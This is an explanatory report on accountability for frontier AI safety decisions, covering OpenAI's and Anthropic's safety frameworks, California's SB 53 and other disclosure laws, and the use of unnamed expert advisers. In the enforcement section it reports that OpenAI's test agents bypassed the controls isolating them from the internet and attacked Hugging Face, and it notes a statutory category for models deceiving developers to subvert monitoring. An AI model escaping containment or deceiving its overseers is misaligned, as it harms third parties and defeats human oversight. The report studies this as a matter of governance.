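# Whistleblowing and accountability for AI safety decisions when advisers are anonymous or staff have left

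## Who makes AI safety decisions, and what holding someone to account requires

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and a senior person then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes that decision largely under its own rules, which it publishes as a safety framework. This document sets out which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold.

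Accountability for an AI safety decision means that an identifiable person or body must explain it to someone who can check the explanation and impose a consequence. This is often hard because companies take advice from unnamed experts, and the employees who ran the tests or approved the release may have left before anybody questions the decision. Outsiders then depend on what the company publishes, on external evaluators who test its models or check its safety practices, and on whistleblowers, people with inside access who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats public disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection as key instruments for making the industry more transparent.

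### A release decision at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. The tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and the company concluded that it could not rule out the "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI called the finding preliminary. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment.

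"The company concluded" covers the work of several people. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), assigns their roles. Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. If the model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

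If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report. This describes the routes by which severe harm could occur, which protection addresses each one, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Consulting outside specialists, for example in biology, is optional.

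The group only advises. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can do so without the group's participation. This arrangement helps accountability because it places the decision with one person. However, Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so the advisers depend on the person they advise for their positions.

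The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The documents differ slightly on the extent of its power. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave the committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The framework from two months later instead gives the full board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

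The chain may also be changing. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal use to public release, and cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. But the post also said that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while under the 2025 framework the group reviews every release in scope. The post is not a formal policy and its wording may be loose, but anyone examining a release from late 2026 should ask whether the group reviewed it at all.

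### The chain at Anthropic

In an earlier version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive specifically responsible for the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found that only Anthropic documented such a post in detail, while the median score on that criterion was zero.

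Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new version as giving a veto over big capability advances to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board. On that reading, several people must agree before the company takes a major step, whereas OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to one person. Mowshowitz doubts that the arrangement binds Anthropic very tightly, because the company can change the policy whenever it likes.

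Some later changes did strengthen outside checking. According to Anthropic's version log (2026), version 3.2 of April 2026 authorised the trust to request external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its deployed models. That version also gave the trust a right to regular briefings and the power to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The log records no change to those powers in version 3.3 of May 2026.

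In the February rewrite, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. That is a serious argument, but the change creates a practical problem for investigators, because a decision that would have broken the old rule may comply with the new one. When a release is contested, they first need to establish which version of the framework was in force on the day of the release.

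### Whose names are public

The most senior decision-makers are the easiest to identify. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. He published the essay announcing this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), under his own name, and Eadicicco (2026) reported the decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced Paul Christiano's appointment to it. Christiano's government experience comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Senior managers sometimes speak publicly too. When OpenAI paused training runs in August, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, explained why in remarks reported in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten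 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

Advisers are harder to identify. OpenAI's framework describes the Safety Advisory Group without listing its members. A company spokesperson once identified Sandhini Agarwal as its chair, in the newsletter Obsolete's article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, but the chair rotates and that name may be out of date. Outside experts can be even harder to identify. For a major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasoning, usually in a system card, the document a developer issues with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It does not promise to publish the names or individual opinions of the experts it consulted. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues printed the names of the people who reviewed their draft, most of them with an affiliation.

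Confidentiality can be defensible. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety, and a detailed expert account of how a safeguard fails would help an attacker. These are stronger reasons to withhold the advice than to withhold the adviser's name, although a weapons expert may have personal reasons to remain anonymous.

### Four requirements of accountability

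Holding someone to account for a release takes a known person, a record, a duty to answer and a possible consequence.

Holding someone to account requires knowing who gave the advice or made the decision, so that someone can question them. At OpenAI, this means finding out whether the chief executive made the decision or designated someone else to make it. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Their study scored written commitments, which may differ from practice, and it predates the 2026 rewrites of the frameworks.

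A record is an account written at the time, before anyone had a reason to improve it. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to show how it meets new laws. In it, the company also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. This helps investigators because they can later compare what the company expected with what happened.

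Whether decision-makers have to answer questions depends on who asks. For example, the Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI's leadership to provide information, while the leadership can refuse a journalist's request.

Consequences may come from inside the company, as when a board reverses a decision, or from the law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and common framework phrases such as "as appropriate" will make violations harder to prove.

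When an adviser is unnamed, outsiders have no known person to hold to account. The record may be excellent and the company may quote from it, but nobody outside can ask the adviser whether the quotation is fair, what evidence the company supplied or whether it paid for the opinion. The duty to answer also lapses, because there is nobody to question. But the executive who relied on the advice is still identifiable and can explain why it was persuasive.

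A departure weakens accountability in a different way. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety leader at OpenAI, left in July 2026 shortly after the release of GPT-5.6, and that Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The report gives no sign that he left to avoid questions. His name is known and the records presumably exist, but his duty to answer is weaker because an employer cannot simply instruct a former employee to come in and explain. The possible consequences are weaker too, because a company cannot dismiss or demote someone who has left. A successor can answer for decisions made in the role, but only as far as the files document them.

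Reassignment damages accountability less than departure does. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up his post as OpenAI's head of preparedness and became an intern on one of its healthcare teams, where the company could still call on him. Accountability is harder when a whole unit disappears. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Unless someone recorded which group took on which duty, it is unclear who should answer later questions about the team's work.

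### Anonymous, confidential and unnamed

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who gives or receives a warning.

- **Anonymous** means that nobody who receives the advice or report knows who gave it. Anthropic's earlier policy let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible violations in this way. The officer could investigate but could not go back to the author for details unless the channel allowed replies.
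- **Confidential** means that the recipient knows the person's identity and outsiders do not. An engineer who gives her name to a regulator, which then leaves it out of its published findings, has reported confidentially.
- An **unnamed expert** is an adviser known to the developer whose name or individual opinion the developer does not publish. A biologist who reviews evidence for the Safety Advisory Group would be one if OpenAI released only a summary of several reviewers' views. Such advice can be unwelcome, as when OpenAI's own advisory council opposed an adult mode for ChatGPT.

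### The company's liability and a person's responsibility

A company is liable when a court or regulator can make it pay or change its conduct, even if nobody identifies the employee at fault. OpenAI's governance framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. These entities remain in place when staff leave, so company liability is more durable than individual accountability.

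Holding an individual responsible requires more evidence, because an investigator has to show what that person knew, what authority they had and how their conduct fell short. The result might be dismissal, removal from a board or, in some cases, a personal legal penalty. A fine against the company can leave these questions unexamined, so an executive who overrode a warning may go on approving releases. Blaming one employee can also let a company escape responsibility for setting an impossible deadline.

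When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important to be a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The company made the agreement, but this requirement applies to how individual directors reach a decision.

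### Secrecy contracts, retaliation and subpoenas

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal specified information. Companies use these agreements to protect trade secrets and security details, but they can also deter people from giving warnings. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Federal inquiries followed his disclosures.

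A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company, even using true or public information. It can therefore silence someone who has no secret to reveal, which is why such terms in OpenAI's exit agreements drew objections.

Retaliation is dismissing or otherwise harming a person because they made a protected report. The two sides usually dispute whether the report was the cause, as in the case of three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. Whistleblower statutes protect only covered employees, and each statute defines that group differently. Company policies may go further than the statutes. Anthropic has an anti-retaliation policy for reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its 2026 revision added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations.

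A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. It can compel former employees, to whom the company's internal rules mostly no longer apply.

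## Tracing a decision through what developers must disclose

Anyone can read what a developer must publish, but few people can subpoena its other records. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Comparing the two shows what a company promised to do before a release and what it says it did. Developers also file confidential reports with governments. Outsiders cannot read them, but the statutes list what they contain, so a legislator or journalist can at least ask for a specific document.

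### What California's SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, gives the full text of the act. SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

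The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

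A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. The most relevant to someone tracing a decision are how the company reviews risks and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively internally, and the governance practices meant to ensure that staff follow this process. The company writes these rules and must follow them. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives an investigator a dated explanation of why a rule changed.

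The act requires developers to publish a transparency report on each model no later than deployment. The report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The act does not require a company to publish the assessments themselves or to mention that an evaluator disagreed.

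Some of the most serious decisions come before deployment, when only the company's own staff are using the model. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow. It covers:

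- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

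SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator therefore needs to know what the company knew when it made the statement, which the published documents rarely show.

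Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and can be up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or file a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but do not face these penalties. A separate part of the act protects certain employees who report dangers or violations.

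### How New York and the European Union differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act close to California's law and added the same $500 million revenue test, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

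The New York bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs from California's law in some ways. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The codified statute, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, uses the same words as the bill. New York's wording should make it harder to satisfy the law with general statements, although a court or regulator will have to decide how much detail is enough.

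New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. California's longer period starts on discovery, which leaves more room to argue about when a company that was still investigating discovered the incident.

California and New York may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of the federal report. California's act has no such requirement, so an investigator there might have to seek the report from the federal government.

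The European Union's AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared these rules with the American statutes in a guide updated in July 2026. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, though the European AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other adequate means. The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

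Under the European rules, developers disclose more to the regulator and less to the public. Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a framework that includes how they allocate responsibility for risk internally. Before placing a model on the EU market, they must also submit a model report justifying why its risks are acceptable. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

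Europe also requires more detailed incident reports. The company must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events, whereas California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. In Europe, the first report is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (whether or not anyone is hurt) and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Of all these filings, the European final report is the most likely to help an investigator trace an incident to a particular decision.

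### Who receives each document, and whom it names

| Document | Who receives it | What the public may not see | Individuals the developer must name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report (California, New York) | The public | Redacted passages | None |
| Summary of risk from internal use (California, New York) | The state office | The whole document | None |
| Incident report (California, New York) | The state office | The whole document, apart from anonymised totals in an annual report | None |
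| Disclosure statement (New York) | The state office | The contacts' details | Three contacts and, at a privately held company, people who own 5% or more |
| Framework and model report (EU code) | The European AI Office | Everything outside any published summary | METR's comparison mentions none |

The state office is the Office of Emergency Services in California and a unit of the Department of Financial Services in New York. California's first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. The figures will be anonymised and combined, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company was responsible.

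The two American statutes allow the same redactions. A developer may remove material from a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the original text for five years. These clauses apply only to published documents, so they give a developer no right to redact an incident report before sending it to the state.

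Neither statute requires a developer to name the author of a risk assessment, the experts who advised on it or the person who approved the release. California's transparency report must include a way for "a natural person" to communicate with the developer, meaning a member of the public rather than a named employee. New York comes closest. It will know who owns 5% of a private AI company, and its disclosure statement must identify three contacts responsible for receiving official enquiries. A company could choose lawyers who had no part in any release, so the state may still not know who approved the company's latest model.

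The same act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or organisation was responsible for harm, but does not require the developer to keep a record of who inside the company was responsible. The New York office could narrow this gap because it has the power to consider further reporting requirements, including requirements for information after an incident.

The European code requires companies to explain how they allocate responsibility, but a summary such as METR's doesn't establish whether they must name people or only posts. Anyone relying on this point would need to check the code itself. From 2028, Illinois will require a signature from the lead auditor on a yearly compliance audit, but not from anyone who made the decision.

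### Following OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows what these documents can establish. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. The announcement set two conditions that readers can check later: stricter security for any continuing work, and outside evaluation before deployment.

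The next step is to compare the announcement with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group either determines whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper research. "Cannot rule out" most naturally suggests that the question was still open, but a company might also use the phrase when treating a model as Critical out of caution.

The difference matters because a Critical finding obliges OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards, but the company paused only some of the work. A partial pause would be consistent with the framework if the group had made no Critical finding, or if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards. Help Net Security's account of the announcement does not rule out either possibility. An investigator should ask which finding the group made and when.

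SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report before giving government testers access to Astra, because that access did not count as deployment. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using Astra internally, it had to send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but the public cannot obtain that summary.

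Release to customers counts as deployment, so OpenAI had to publish the transparency report by then. Readers should be able to use it to check the August promises. The report must give the extent of outside evaluation, and its summary of results should show what OpenAI eventually concluded about the Critical threshold. If OpenAI placed Astra on the EU market, it also had to give the European AI Office a justification for accepting the remaining risk. That document may be the fullest account of the decision outside the company.

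OpenAI could comply with all of this and still leave important facts out of public view:

- The names of the Safety Advisory Group members and outside specialists who reviewed Astra.
- Whether any of them opposed the release, and on what grounds.
- Whether the chief executive approved the release personally or designated someone else to do it.

The answers should still be in the company's files, because OpenAI has promised to document the group's decisions. An investigator can therefore ask specifically for the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report, the group's recommendation and whatever document records the final approval. If the investigator asked for "all safety documents" instead, OpenAI could more easily respond with material that is already public.

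It also matters which OpenAI document counts as its framework under SB 53, because the penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one the statute requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the new laws, but the detailed rules on who decides are in the older *Preparedness Framework*. If those rules are not part of the required framework, the attorney general might have to argue instead that OpenAI made misleading statements about how it manages risk.

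### Enforcement so far

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises the state's account, in which about 700 AI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days in July. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had been testing these agents and has acknowledged that its experimental models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

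The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. Both could lead to penalties under SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 leaves such laws in place, so the state can use them for conduct that SB 53 also covers. Under the unfair competition law, the Attorney General is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, the surrender of profits and an order to stop the alleged practices.

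The attack shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to subvert its controls in the way the act describes. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents did so, particularly because they were undergoing a cybersecurity test.

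California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may get more time to report than one that notices immediately. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may not use the same definition of an incident. Even if they do, the gap would not prove a breach of SB 53, because many of the incidents may have fallen outside the statutory definition. But it does suggest that a reader who relied on OpenAI's publications would have known about at most a third of the incidents.

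The larger figure emerged during an official investigation. Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

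The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", the placeholder that California plaintiffs use for defendants they cannot yet identify. No executive is a named defendant, and neither is OpenAI OpCo LLC, which OpenAI's governance framework makes responsible for complying with SB 53. The attorney general was able to sue without knowing who approved the tests, though the case may eventually reveal it.

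Officials elsewhere are also asking OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, while the California complaint describes agents that escaped from a research environment. The difference affects what OpenAI had to publish, because SB 53 requires a transparency report for a deployment but not for an internal test.

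### What Carnegie recommends for SB 53

The most substantial review of how California should implement the act came out six days before the lawsuit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, describes SB 53 as an attempt to escape a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, the public may suffer serious harm. The act relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies a way to check on them.

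The paper describes SB 53 as a critical first step and concludes that how well it works will depend on choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The figures in the OpenAI complaint support that last recommendation. If officials learned of most of the alleged incidents only by investigating, routine reporting was not giving them the information they needed.

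The report is also a good example of disclosure because it names its writers and advisory group and records where several of them went afterwards. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. Another is now at Anthropic, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI. Readers can consider these moves when weighing the recommendations. A developer's transparency report does not have to include comparable information about the people who assessed a model.

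California may soon require more of developers. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and the authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The announcement named four experts who had advised on the recommendations and gave their affiliations. The proposals are not yet law. Wiblin, who supports them, noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature would return on 7 December and that the incoming governor had promised to follow through, but he also warned of a possible court challenge.

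### How much a developer should be able to withhold

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A full account of how a model broke out of a test environment could help somebody repeat the attack, and the California legislature found that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response. xAI made a commercial argument when it sued over a different California law, which requires companies to disclose their training data. It argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Staff may also write more candidly about a model's dangers if they do not expect competitors and journalists to read every draft.

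These arguments apply more strongly to technical details than to the facts that accountability depends on. Competitors and attackers gain little from learning who approved a release, when they approved it, or how many advisers opposed it, although publishing a name could in some cases expose a specialist to threats or recruitment by a hostile group. A developer that withholds the approver's identity as a trade secret should have to explain what the secret is.

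Under the present rules, a developer might never have to disclose who approved a decision. SB 53 lets the developer make the first decision about what to redact. The company must keep the original text for five years, but the act gives no agency an express right to demand it, so the attorney general would need a subpoena or a lawsuit. The retention rule also covers only material that the company removed from a published document. If the company never wrote the approver's name in the transparency report, the rule doesn't require it to keep a record of the name.

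A reasonable compromise would require developers to give the state fuller records than the public can see. For each release, the developer could confidentially file the approver's name, the advisers' names and any written dissent with the state office, and publish the date of the decision and the decision-maker's position. New York's act offers a precedent, since from 2027 the state will collect the names of a developer's contacts without publishing them. The state would know whom to ask about a decision even if the approver had left the company, but the public would have to trust the office to read the filings and act on them.

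## Weighing safety advice from experts who are not named

Even if a regulator held the advisers' names in confidence, the public would have only the company's account of their advice. Companies usually give that account in a sentence or two, saying, for example, that mental-health experts helped make a chatbot safer. That may be true, but it leaves open whether the experts thought the product was ready for release.

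### What OpenAI's physician network did

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. They belong to its Global Physician Network, which *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes as a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI does not name them in the announcement, so they are unnamed rather than anonymous.

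According to the announcement, each of the 170 experts did at least one of four things: write ideal answers to difficult prompts, analyse the chatbot's responses, rate the safety of responses, or give general guidance. None of these tasks amounts to approving a release. Because any one task was enough to be counted, a psychiatrist who rated hundreds of responses counts the same as a family doctor who wrote a few sample answers.

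The announcement's opening lines mention the 170 experts alongside a 65–80% fall in responses that did not meet OpenAI's standards. That figure is OpenAI's own estimate, not a finding by the experts. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 responses found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. The figures may differ only because the clinicians judged deliberately difficult conversations, while OpenAI's estimates for everyday use took a different model as the baseline.

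Neither percentage shows how often the new model still fails. If the old model gave a bad answer in 40 of 100 hard conversations, halving the rate would leave 20. OpenAI published only the reduction the clinicians found, not the failure rates.

OpenAI's later statements give different figures for the experts. Its healthcare products page credits more than 260 licensed physicians with reviewing over 600,000 responses. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, August 2026) refers to "more than 260 mental health experts". Without names or a breakdown by field, outsiders cannot tell whether the mental-health group grew from 170 or the company started counting doctors from other specialties.

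A company can give useful detail about its advisers without naming them. In describing how ChatGPT takes earlier warning signs into account, OpenAI said its advisers' expertise included forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm. It also said what they advised on, including when the system should write a safety summary and how long the model should keep considering it. Readers can judge whether those specialists suited those questions, but not whether OpenAI took their advice.

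### A named council whose advice is private

OpenAI also names some of its advisers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The council had eight members, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them with their affiliations. The members discuss policy and product design in recurring meetings, while clinicians in the physician network mostly work on the model's responses. The council cannot veto decisions, but OpenAI makes clear who should answer for them: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

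Because OpenAI named the council's members, outsiders could immediately check their expertise and connections. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* also noted that one member, Robert Ross, had previously advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit. Neither fact shows that the council gave poor advice, and the physician network does include suicide-prevention specialists. But nobody outside OpenAI could check the network's members in the same way.

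Naming advisers also lets outsiders notice when they leave. A later version of OpenAI's page lists six members and omits Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford without mentioning a change. In August 2026 OpenAI quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. She is probably the former council member, although the announcement does not identify her as one. Someone assessing the council's independence would want to know when she joined the company, although specialists often move into industry and the move need not have affected her advice.

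Knowing the members' names does not tell readers what they advised. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the company was working closely with both groups on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults choose someone to be notified when they may need support. The update did not mention that the company and the council had reportedly disagreed a month earlier.

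### The council's advice on adult mode

The disagreement was over a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text for adults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the idea in October 2025, hours after the company introduced the council, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026.

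In January, OpenAI briefed the council on its progress. The members reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead anyway.

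OpenAI postponed the launch at the start of March. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Later that month, the Wall Street Journal made the council's opposition public. On 26 March OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted.

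The evidence for these events varies in strength. OpenAI spokespeople confirmed the March delay and the later hold. The account of the January meeting comes from the Journal. The Decoder and Engadget, which summarised the Journal's report, do not identify the council member who made the remark or the person who disclosed it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* includes OpenAI's replies on other points but no denial that the council objected.

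The two summaries also differ on what the council did. The Decoder reports that the members voted against the plan, while Engadget describes a unanimous warning. A formal vote would probably have left a record, which is less certain for a shared warning in a meeting. An investigator should therefore ask for the minutes, the briefing materials and any written response from the company.

The reporting does not establish that the council persuaded OpenAI to drop its plan for an adult chatbot. Sriram reported for Reuters that the Financial Times, which broke the news that OpenAI had shelved the plan, relied on people familiar with the matter and described concerns among employees and investors. In Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, two unnamed people said the developers had difficulty removing illegal sexual scenarios from the model's output. According to The Next Web's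 *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), some investors saw little upside for the risk to the company's reputation, and that objection may have been decisive.

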